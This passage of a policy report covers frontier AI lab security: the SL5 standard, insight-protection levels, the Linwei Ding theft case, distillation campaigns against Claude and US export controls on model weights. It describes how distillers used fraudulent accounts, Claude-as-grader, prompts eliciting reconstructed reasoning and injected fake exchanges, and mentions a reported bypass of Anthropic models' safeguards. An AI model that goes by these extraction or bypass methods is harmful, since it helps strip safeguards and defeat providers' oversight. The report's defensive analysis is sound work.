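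The SL5 Task Force is trying to work out how labs could reach SL5, the highest security level. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) described it as a group of about 40 people from across the industry. She leads it with Phil Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology. The group aimed to give American labs the option of using SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* now mentions more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and data-centre operators.

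In 2026 the group published the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It has 43 controls covering facilities, hardware and the workforce, and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. That is fewer controls than RAND's SL3 set has, because this first version covers only the requirements that take longest to meet, which labs must plan for years ahead. Both sets build on the same NIST catalogue, so a developer could use them together.

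The proposed data centre keeps the weights in a protected zone and physically limits how much data can cross the zone's boundary. According to the standard's *Security Architecture*, this limit should prevent the weights from leaving even if other measures fail. The building would follow part of the American directive for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, including protection against entry and signals leaking from equipment. How much of the directive applies depends on whether the lab wants to protect only its weights and encryption keys or also to prevent sabotage and the theft of methods.

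The standard leaves important technical problems unsolved. Its *Open Questions* include whether AI chips that meet the security requirements will be available in time. Another concerns training runs that use several data centres at once. If connections between the sites can't be made secure enough, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on physical media, which would severely restrict such training or rule it out.

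The group has started testing its ideas by building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme. The profile describes the goal as reaching SL5 for the labs' core internal operations, which avoids many of the problems of serving the public.

Labs probably can't meet every SL5 requirement on their own, and RAND expected that they would need help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will increasingly help less well-resourced attackers. A security level that stops a crime syndicate today might therefore not stop one with the same budget in a few years.

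### Whether security against states is feasible and worth the cost

Aschenbrenner wanted whole labs, including staff and research methods, to be secure against China, and thought this would take something like a government project. Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI researcher, has a narrower goal. In his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he wants very strong protection for the weights of the few models that need it. He expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much because they spread so easily.

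Brundage acknowledges that attackers can be formidable, citing the Chinese theft of millions of American security clearance applications and Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars. But he also gives examples of successful defense. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on an American city, and companies routinely protect the cryptographic keys that much of the internet's security depends on. He thinks hardware and software could make stealing weights more like breaking into a deep vault, while still letting ordinary questions and answers pass in and out.

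These comparisons support his case only in part. They show that strong security and regular use can go together, but not that anyone can achieve both for a frontier model. A nuclear weapon has to be ready for use, but unlike a frontier model, it isn't used millions of times a day. A small device uses a cryptographic key for a few simple operations, whereas a frontier model runs on many chips and complicated software. The size of the weights does give defenders an advantage, since a key is so small that even a tiny leak could reveal it.

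No such demonstration exists yet. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and thought the most advanced measures might take about five years to develop. The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 fits that estimate, but depends on hardware that may not arrive in time. Even a finished SL5 data centre would leave some doubt, because successful OC5 operations often remain secret. Brundage is right that nobody has given a convincing argument that weights can't be protected. But no lab can yet buy or build the security against the most capable states that Aschenbrenner demands.

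Brundage also hopes to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it, so that a rival that can buy enough chips would prefer to train its own. That standard may be too low when chip controls keep a rival from buying enough chips. The rival may then be unable to recreate the model soon at any price, so theft could still be its best option. Chip controls therefore increase the security that labs need.

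The two also disagree about the burden of security measures, which neither has measured. Aschenbrenner was willing to accept a 10% slowdown in research. Brundage uses 50% as an example of a slowdown that no company could tolerate, since each is only a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He thinks most individual measures would slow research by much less than that, but that introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive. He considers lost speed a greater burden than the expense of guards and equipment.

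How much of a burden security is depends largely on what a lab tries to protect. Brundage thinks requiring security clearances for everyone at frontier companies is unworkable, because many essential researchers aren't American citizens. If only a few dozen people had direct access to the weights, a lab could vet them thoroughly and let everyone else work through an interface. Protecting methods would affect far more people, because researchers need to discuss their ideas.

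Competition discourages companies from tightening security. A company that does so alone slows its own research while its rivals carry on, and a theft may never do it any visible damage. Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing new protections and to publish what they learn. This would make the measures cheaper, but a competitor that chose not to use them would still have an advantage.

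Brundage's plan is the more realistic of the two for protecting model weights. It would apply the strongest protection only where size and limited access make it practical, and it wouldn't require every researcher to work as if in an intelligence agency. But it would leave many methods exposed, and Aschenbrenner considered their loss more urgent than the loss of weights.

Aschenbrenner's urgency is easier to defend than the scope of his demands. Labs can introduce SL3 controls within a year, but physical isolation, special chips and a vetted workforce take much longer. If a lab designs a data centre in 2026 without room for these measures, that data centre may still hold the lab's most valuable models in 2029.

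## Leaks through copied methods and model outputs

A lab can lose much of its advantage even if no one steals its weights. Its researchers know how they built the model, and some of them will change jobs, talk to friends or take files with them. Its customers can save the model's answers and train a competing model on them. Isolated storage and limits on outgoing data protect the weights but do little to stop either kind of leak.

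### Why methods are hard to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights to include new architectures, better ways of cleaning data, and techniques that improve a model after its initial training or make it faster to run. They exclude weights, raw data and anything already public.

The same training recipe may exist in code on several laptops, internal documentation, slides for the company's leaders and the memories of the people who developed it. A thief needs only to copy the code, steal a document or get a researcher to describe the recipe. A lab can move its weights to a few guarded servers, but it can't confine people's knowledge that way.

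How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where they keep it and whether outsiders can detect it. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is difficult to steal in full, but a useful trick may fit into a few sentences. The most valuable insights are not always the largest. Experts RAND consulted said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

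The risk that a secret leaks depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it leaks within the year is then 18% if 20 people know it and 87% if 200 do.

Rivals can also learn from the product. When a company sells a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, competitors find out that the approach works and can try to reproduce it. A subtle improvement to the training procedure may leave no visible sign in the product, so a lab can keep it secret for longer if its staff don't disclose it.

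### How methods leave a lab

Researchers share many methods deliberately. Every rival can read a paper as soon as it is published, and a conference talk may reveal more than the speaker intended. People who change employers also take their knowledge with them, which a physical search cannot detect.

For methods that a lab wants to keep, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the nine categories that RAND had already used for weights. Most come from the earlier list. The six new ones are:

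- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- exploiting what former employees know
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives insights away

Most of these would be nearly useless for stealing weights. A photograph of a screen could capture a short technique in full, but almost none of a file measured in terabytes.

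Twenty experts assessed the attacks around a workshop in May 2025, ten of them in person. They were most worried about human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and employees who say too much. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and the open-source software that labs build on. Each expert judged only whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means the experts agreed that an attack could work, and it doesn't measure the chance of success.

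AI tools also create new routes for leaks. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show an engineer parts of a project they aren't allowed to see. Security staff at frontier labs told the researchers that this was a growing concern.

### The case of Linwei Ding

An employee carried out the best documented theft of AI secrets, without sophisticated hacking. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he began copying files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and uploaded more than 1,000 over about a year. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. He downloaded them to his own computer in December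 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company.

By then Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he circulated a document that mentioned his experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

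In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* presented the crimes as theft for the benefit of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge found the evidence insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

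The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a systematic and brazen effort. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

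In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. It accused one of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, of giving Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

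Ding's files were mostly about the machines and software used for training, and less about how to train a better model. His lawyers argued that large numbers of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still convicted him, but both arguments matter for security because wide access made the theft easy and it is uncertain how much any Chinese developer gained from it.

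Criminal law also works slowly. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload, and the verdict took almost two more years. Many AI techniques would have lost their value by then. Prosecution can't recover information that has already been passed on, though it may deter other engineers.

### Five levels of protection for insights

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its security levels (SLs) for weights. Each insight level includes the ones below it. A lab also needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because they can reveal some of the methods used to make them. The two levels don't have to match, though. If a lab thinks spies are more interested in its weights, it might choose SL4 for those and ISL2 for its methods.

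| Level | Main additions for insights | Separation between projects |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, private copies of AI tools for internal tests | None |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices and channels, security training, exit procedures for leavers | Teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels on documents, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour, no personal devices or removable storage | Formal compartments with access lists and their own confidentiality agreements |
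| ISL4 | Isolated networks, shielded and soundproofed rooms, restrictions on travel and publication | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart |
| ISL5 | Vetted staff, no remote work, isolated and hardened buildings | Nobody works in more than one top compartment, and each has its own suppliers |

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. RAND treats it as the central principle of insight security because a lab can't remove every copy of an insight from laptops, documents and memories, but it can limit how much anyone can learn from a single copy or person.

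Suppose a lab divides its secrets into five compartments and assigns 40 of the 200 people to each. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking within the year, there is still an 87% chance that something leaks. But each compartment has only a 33% chance of leaking, and the chance that all five leak is about 0.4%. Without compartments, a single leaker could reveal everything. The benefit disappears if managers or shared computer systems have access to all five, which is why the higher levels restrict both.

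Ding is the kind of attacker that ISL3 should stop. Its measures include software that blocks the transfer of sensitive files and systems that flag unusual behaviour, such as a year of steady copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could introduce ISL3 and still be recognisable as a company, although researchers would notice the restrictions.

### What ISL4 and ISL5 would cost research

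At ISL4, the level meant to stop ordinary state operations, security would affect researchers' private lives. They would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications and media appearances for review. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Offices where people work on insights would have no wireless internet, and guards would screen staff as they left. Engineers couldn't use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Employees would also have to take holidays and rotate duties so colleagues could spot anything odd while they were away.

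ISL5 would confine all work on the most sensitive insights to approved buildings cut off from outside networks. It might require on-site housing. The rules would allow no exceptions, even for urgent system repairs.

The ban on working in more than one top compartment may do the most damage to research. Someone improving the training data often needs to know what the architecture team has changed, and advances can come from combining ideas that neither group would have combined alone.

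The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, and about the importance of insider threats. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential. Supporters of strict security and those who stressed its burden on researchers generally accepted that it would be very disruptive and that only such measures would keep out a capable state. They disagreed more about priorities than about facts.

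The choice therefore depends on what the insights are worth, which RAND leaves each organisation to judge. Isolated buildings and vetted workforces can take years to prepare, while some insights stay valuable for only weeks, so a lab can't wait for a great discovery before building a facility to protect it. To justify building one in advance, the lab would have to expect a long series of discoveries that rivals wouldn't soon make themselves. A small, separate team working on a few problems likely to yield such discoveries could justify ISL4 more easily than a whole company could.

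### How outputs become training data

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

The developer first writes a large number of prompts that exercise the wanted skill, such as fixing faults in software. It sends them to the teacher, saves the responses and discards the bad ones, for example by checking whether the repaired program runs. It then trains the student to produce the responses that remain. With N pairs of prompts x and responses y, training reduces the quantity

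L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's response to that prompt. L falls as the teacher's responses become more likely. The procedure is the same next-word prediction that the student went through in its first training, but with examples from a better model instead of text from the internet.

A teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The student can learn from the teacher's judgement this way without copying its wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used the company's model Claude as a grader, asking it for grades based on a set of criteria. Other developers used Claude to generate tens of thousands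 of tasks for reinforcement learning.

A model's reasoning steps are especially useful as training data, and companies often hide them from customers. Anthropic found prompts that gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind that response. These steps may not match how the model reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from them how to solve similar problems.

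### What distillation passes on

A student model learns mainly the skills its developer asked about. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reviews more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. But distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller models that cost less to run, which may be enough for a factory that needs an AI system for one purpose.

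The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training methods. It must also already be fairly capable, because examples of expert programming are of little use to a model that barely understands code. And when the teacher improves, the student's developer has to collect answers again. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

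Distillation is less likely to transfer safeguards than skills. Anthropic warns that distilled models probably won't keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. This is plausible, since a developer collecting useful answers has no reason to keep the refusals. But the developer can add its own safeguards, so leaving them out would be a choice.

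### Why chip controls and weight security don't stop it

Training on collected answers takes very little computing. Anthropic's largest reported case involved 28.8 million exchanges. If each response had 1,000 tokens, that would make about 29 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, so a student with 100 billion parameters would need

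6 × (100 billion) × (29 billion) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations.

That is less than 0.2% of the 10^25 operations that mark a very large training run. A hundred H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could finish the computation in under three days. The conclusion would hold even if the responses were several times longer than assumed.

Anthropic, which supports chip controls, argues that distillation makes them more important because a developer needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. The calculation only partly supports this argument. A developer needs a lot of computing to train a good base model and then run reinforcement learning on it, and chip controls limit both of these steps but hardly limit the copying itself.

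The limits on outgoing data that protect weights don't stop distillation either. The 29 billion tokens would come to roughly 116 gigabytes of text, about 4% of the size of the 2.8-terabyte weights file in the earlier example. The 28.8 million exchanges were spread over about 45 days, so the text would have averaged 2.6 gigabytes a day. A text service with 100 million users might send out a thousand times as much each day. A limit strict enough to stop the distiller would also block the service's customers.

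Export law has a similar gap. American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published its first detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of running a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, with almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that this campaign targeted software engineering and the reasoning that AI agents need.

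| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning for AI agents |

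Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and the timing of requests. In some cases the data led to named researchers or matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't examine these records, though Anthropic says other companies sometimes saw the same people on their platforms. In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

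In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, sent agency heads a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also say that DeepSeek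 used the outputs to train V3 and R1, the models that made it famous. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies point out that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of obtaining this data.

The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't mean the government ordered or organised anything. An embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered questions from The Next Web or other reporters.

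In private, Chinese officials were less absolute. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, an American official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Reuters also found documents in which Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents concern distillation in general, so they don't show that the government approves of using fraudulent accounts.

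### Account checks, detection and altered answers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through proxy services that resell it. These services run large networks of accounts, some on Anthropic's own platform and some through cloud companies, and replace any account that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

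Stricter identity checks make new accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them in the programmes that proxy services abused most, which are those for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. These checks can't stop a service from using real people's accounts. According to the three agencies, Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

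Detection systems look for patterns across accounts. A request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts with shared payment details are suspicious. Volume alone may be a weak signal, since the figures for the Alibaba campaign work out to only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could reach. Companies can spot coordination more easily if they share what they know, because distillers automatically switch to another provider when one blocks them. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and the White House has promised to share information with AI companies.

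A company can also make its answers less useful for training. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic introduced a feature in October that stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation. The aim is to make it harder for users to extract Claude's reasoning through methods such as inserting an invented exchange and asking the model to continue from it.

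The three agencies go further and suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. That could spoil a student model's training data before its developer noticed. But companies will often suspect the wrong accounts. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of these while also flagging 1% of ordinary accounts. For every distiller caught, more than ten innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas customers whose accounts were blocked could at least complain.

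The legal options remain mostly threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. According to Zhou, the government had not added any of the accused developers to the list for distillation by mid-October. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

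### Conversations bought from third parties

Martindale thinks direct distillation may be fairly simple to stop, but that it is much harder to stop a developer from buying other people's conversations with a model. An app or proxy service that passes its users' questions to an American model can keep copies of the answers. It could then sell them to a developer, who would not need an account with the model's provider.

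None of these defences deals with this well. The questions come from genuine customers trying to solve their own problems, so their requests show no coordinated pattern and identity checks reveal nothing wrong. Altering the answers would harm the users the company wants to keep. An AI company can forbid resale in its contracts, but it would have to discover a sale before it could enforce the ban, and American courts may be unable to act against a seller abroad.

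A buyer of logs can't choose the questions or use the teacher model to grade its own model's answers, and it has to search through a lot of ordinary chat for useful examples. This makes bought logs less useful for building one particular skill. But long records of people working with an AI agent on real software would be valuable, because they contain realistic tasks that a developer might not think to invent. The scale of this trade is unknown.

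### How much of China's progress distillation explains

There is good evidence that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale. Several companies and agencies have reported it, and Reuters found evidence in Chinese documents of extensive use of American models' outputs, including to build training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. It is much less certain that distillation accounts for most of what Chinese developers' models can do.

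The number of exchanges measures how much the companies took but doesn't show how much it helped them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector, even though Anthropic now attributes campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the developers could do.

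The amounts are also small compared with a full training run. Even the 29 billion tokens assumed for Alibaba would be a tiny part of the trillions that a modern language model is trained on. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million tokens if they were the same average length. That can't have given a model most of its knowledge, though DeepSeek allegedly took data from three other American model families as well. Unemployment Labs found that Chinese companies have also spent months training on thousands of Nvidia's best chips, which would make little sense if copying answers were enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, and they count distillation among these.

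But token counts can understate the effect. Late in training, a model may gain more from a few thousand well-chosen solutions to hard problems than from billions of words of web text, because by then it lacks examples of expert work more than general knowledge. Graded answers can help even more. Developers also wouldn't have run thousands of false accounts if they could get equally good outputs from open models.

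Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites distillation to argue that Chinese progress doesn't prove chip controls ineffective. These interests don't make their figures wrong, but they are a reason to be cautious about concluding that the accused companies depend on copying just because they copied. The Chinese government has an equally strong interest in crediting its own researchers.

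Distillation probably explains more of the progress in coding and agent tasks, which the campaigns targeted, than in general ability. It may well have shortened China's lag in those areas by some months. The agencies describe it as the core of these companies' strategy, which is a stronger claim than the published numbers support.

Anthropic's new safeguards may provide better evidence. If they work and the next Chinese models fall further behind in coding but not elsewhere, distillation was important. A general slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the United States tightened its rules on rented chips a few weeks after the safeguards appeared.

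## Export controls on model weights

American export law doesn't cover distillation, but since 2025 the US government has twice tried to control AI models. It first issued a rule on the weights of the most advanced models but never enforced it. It then sent a private letter to one company and withdrew it after 18 days. Since 19 November 2026, no American export classification has covered model weights.

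### The weights control in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091, an export classification that covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total. The classification didn't necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code.

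A developer would need about 16,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, to perform 10^26 operations in three months. BIS didn't believe any existing model met the conditions, so it wrote the control for models it expected soon.

A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS intended to refuse most applications, except those for exports to a list of close partners. Even for exports to a partner country, it would presumptively have refused a licence if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

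The control had three exclusions:

- weights that their developer had published
- closed models built from published weights with limited further training, up to 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher
- closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful published model

American export regulations generally don't cover published information, because a licence requirement can't stop foreigners from getting something anyone can download. Officials also judged at the time that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks.

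The third exclusion meant that the threshold would rise as open models grew. Suppose someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would then need no licence, even though that is twice the original threshold. This exemption makes sense if the open model is at least as good, but the rule compared models only by their training operations, and training methods improve. If the closed model came a year later and was trained with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute would be twice that of the open model, and its developer could still export the weights without a licence.

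### How the rule connected weights, chips and data centres

The Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* counts 18 countries in the first. The second was a large group of countries, each with a limit on how many advanced chips it could receive. The third consisted of countries under arms embargoes, including China. Data-centre operators could apply for approval as "validated end users", which let them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. An operator with universal approval could build in many countries but had to limit the share of its computing power in each region. An operator with national approval received a fixed allocation for one country.

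Both kinds of approval came with conditions on security and access. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), approved operators that built data centres in second-tier countries to run controlled models would have had to introduce extensive security measures from 2026.

Another provision applied American export law to the weights of sufficiently advanced models that foreign developers trained or modified on chips subject to that law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies to treat certain requests to help train a model covered by 4E091 as a red flag, a sign of a possible violation that they must investigate.

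Together, these provisions covered several ways around the chip controls:

| How a rival might get round the chip controls | What the Diffusion Rule added |
|---|---|
| Buy American chips through another country | Worldwide licences and limits for each country |
| Rent a cloud company's chips to train a model | A red flag that the company had to investigate |
| Obtain a model that someone else trained abroad on American chips | American jurisdiction over the weights |
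| Steal weights from a foreign data centre | Security conditions for approved operators |

Brazil, for example, was in the second tier. An American company that wanted to run a controlled model there would have needed permission for both the chips and the weights, and its data centre would have had to meet the security conditions. The Diffusion Rule made good security a condition of doing business abroad, whereas Biden's 2023 executive order had only required companies to report on their clusters and how they protected their weights.

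Export law applies only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign person inside it. The rule would therefore have improved security at certain foreign sites but not at the labs' American headquarters and data centres. Since a thief needs only the least protected copy, a lab that met every condition at a site in Brazil could still have had its weights stolen from a less secure one in California.

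### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The Commerce Department objected to the rule as a whole. According to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, the department said the rule burdened industry unnecessarily, "stifled American innovation" and caused friction with countries it had put in the second tier. These objections apply mostly to the worldwide licensing of chips, and none implies that a company should be free to send its most advanced weights anywhere.

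BIS published new guidance on the same day, but it covered chips and computing services and did not replace the control on model weights. It warned that training a model for a company headquartered in China could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that a foreign company doing so might be added to the Entity List.

A formal repeal took much longer. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The Diffusion Rule formally remained law until November, and companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

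### The letter to Anthropic

ECCN 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when the government decided in June 2026 that two of Anthropic's models were too dangerous for foreigners to use. The government instead used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters normally name particular customers, and broader public restrictions often follow.

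The letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June went much further. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before Anthropic provided its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The Diffusion Rule had exempted at least some permanent employees from its controls on model weights.

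Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. An IP address can suggest which country a customer is in but not the customer's nationality, and the letter also covered foreigners living in America. A company would have to check the citizenship of every user, including every employee of every business customer.

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons for sending it, and those reasons are less certain than the letter's requirements. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company contacted senior officials after researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. The method supposedly gave users unrestricted access to the models' hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

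Anthropic confirmed that the government was worried about ways of bypassing its safeguards, but said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Both sides agreed that someone had reported a way around the safeguards, but they disagreed about how serious it was, which outsiders can't judge without the technical details. If other models did have the same weaknesses, a letter to one company would have done little to keep foreign hackers from exploiting them.

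Just Security adds that it wasn't clear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a link to the Department of War's February decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk, but this remains speculation.

The government's legal reasons are clearer. The letter relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, under BIS regulations, allows the agency to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter did not rely on ECCN 4E091.

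Mayer Brown thinks there was public evidence for such a risk, given what the models could reportedly do. But it questions the letter's breadth, because the government had never before used a rule about hostile intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose. The firm also doubts that an AI model counts as "technology" under the law. The legal definition covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name that item. The regulations' definition does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996.

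The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

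By then an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to have the directive struck down, partly on the grounds that it exceeded the Commerce Department's powers.

Another American developer avoided a letter by cooperating. Also on 26 June, it announced that it had shown the government its new models in advance and, at the government's request, would first release them only to a small group of trusted partners. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process for such cooperation. The government could therefore get a restricted release by asking, although a company that had seen Anthropic's models go offline two weeks earlier may not have felt entirely free to refuse.

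### Using a model and holding its weights

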